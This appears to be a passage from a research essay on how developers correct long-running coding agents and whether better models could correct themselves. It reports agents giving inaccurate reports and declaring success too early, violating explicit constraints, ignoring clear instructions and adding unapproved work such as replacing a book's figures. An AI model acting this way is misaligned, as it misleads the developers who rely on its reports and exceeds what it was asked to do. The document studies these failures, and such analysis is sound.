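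Developers also relied on passing tests, skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding it "looked legit". Such review provides some protection, but a reviewer who doesn't know the technology may not recognise a mistake.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, before agents could do much of what they do now. The tasks were also small, which limits how far the findings apply to runs of many hours. More recently, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared 2025 writings by four early adopters with a 2026 survey of practitioners. Agents had taken on more of the work, but people remained accountable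 for it. Ververs and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep redefining their role relative to the agent.

### What this means for aligning an agent

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. For coding agents, Tang and colleagues distinguish the developer's instructions (what she explicitly asks for) from her intentions (what she actually wants). A specification is an attempt to put both in writing before the work starts.

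The cases above suggest that this is not enough for a long run. The approved task file for the book did not include replacing the figures, and the agent added that work after misreading a message. The authors had to send another message to correct it. If a document needs continuing correction of this kind, it cannot align a long-running agent by itself, and alignment has to continue while the agent works.

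However, many of the recorded corrections do not support this argument. Tang and colleagues attribute 36.5 percent of their episodes to an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 15.4 percent to ambiguous or incomplete instructions. They could not determine the cause in another 26.9 percent. When an agent ignores a clear instruction, the text already contains what the agent needs, so a more reliable model could remove the problem without further correction. The shares are rough, since the language model's labels for causes matched the experts' in 72 percent of a sample, but agents probably failed to follow clear instructions more often than they were given ambiguous or incomplete ones.

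The argument therefore depends mainly on gaps in the text, changes of mind, and outdated documents, which Xu and Wu found agents may follow even when the code contradicts them. Better writing can reduce all three but is unlikely to eliminate them, because people learn what they want partly by looking at what the agent has built.

Somebody can correct the agent without watching it constantly, through a review of the plan, a question halfway through or an inspection at the end. But longer runs make each of these harder. There is more to inspect, the final report covers only about one action in eleven, and a wrong assumption has more time to affect other work. Tang and colleagues doubt that continuous review by developers can scale to agents that work in the background for long periods. If they are right, the least supervised agents have the greatest need for some other source of correction.

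### Whether better models could correct themselves

One could reply that agents will come to correct the mismatch themselves. People had to correct them because they overlooked constraints, misjudged projects and reported success too early, and better models will make these mistakes less often. On this view, human correction is needed only while the technology is immature, and a good enough agent would need only the document and access to the situation.

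There is evidence that agents correct some of these mismatches themselves. In Abenhaim's refactoring, the agent corrected its own work before a person ran the program. On first review, the reviewing agent in Abdo and Brom's workflow reported defects serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and task file. Nobody established how many of the reported defects were real, but the agent was right about the unapproved figure tasks. In another project, the coordinating agent restored the files after the sync program sent an entire folder to the trash.

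In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of that fall may reflect a shift towards command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per message than sessions in code editors (0.051 against 0.132). Inaccurate reports and violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of episodes. Because the overall rate fell, these problems did not necessarily become more frequent, but they seem to be improving more slowly than faulty code.

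OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. These are the company's own figures, and an automated classifier judged the outcomes. Still, they show that a strong agent's success rate can include a lot of human steering, so a rise in success is not by itself evidence that agents have taken over the correcting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also gives mixed support. Limited use of a long-running model exposed failures that fixed evaluations had missed, but training the model to remember instructions over long runs helped.

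An agent that corrects itself also has to stop when nothing is left to correct. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who repeatedly asked agents to improve code that was already clean. Every model kept editing for several turns, and agents started editing again after declaring the task done. Similarly, the reviewing agent in Abdo and Brom's workflow returned only five clean reports in 111 reviews, although its instructions described a clean report as the normal result. Some of the repeated reviews did find new blocking defects.

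A better test of the reply would sort interventions by whether the agent could have found the missing information in the specification, the code or test output, or whether only the developer had it, perhaps because she had just changed her mind. If the reply is right, better models should need far fewer interventions that repeat what the files already contain. They should still need people for information that is in no file, although they may get better at guessing it and at noticing when they are guessing.

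In the figure case, a better model might have noticed that the authors' reply did not answer its question, or acted on the reviewer's warning, and asked again. Asking again would have prevented the replacement, but the authors would still have had to say which figures they wanted.
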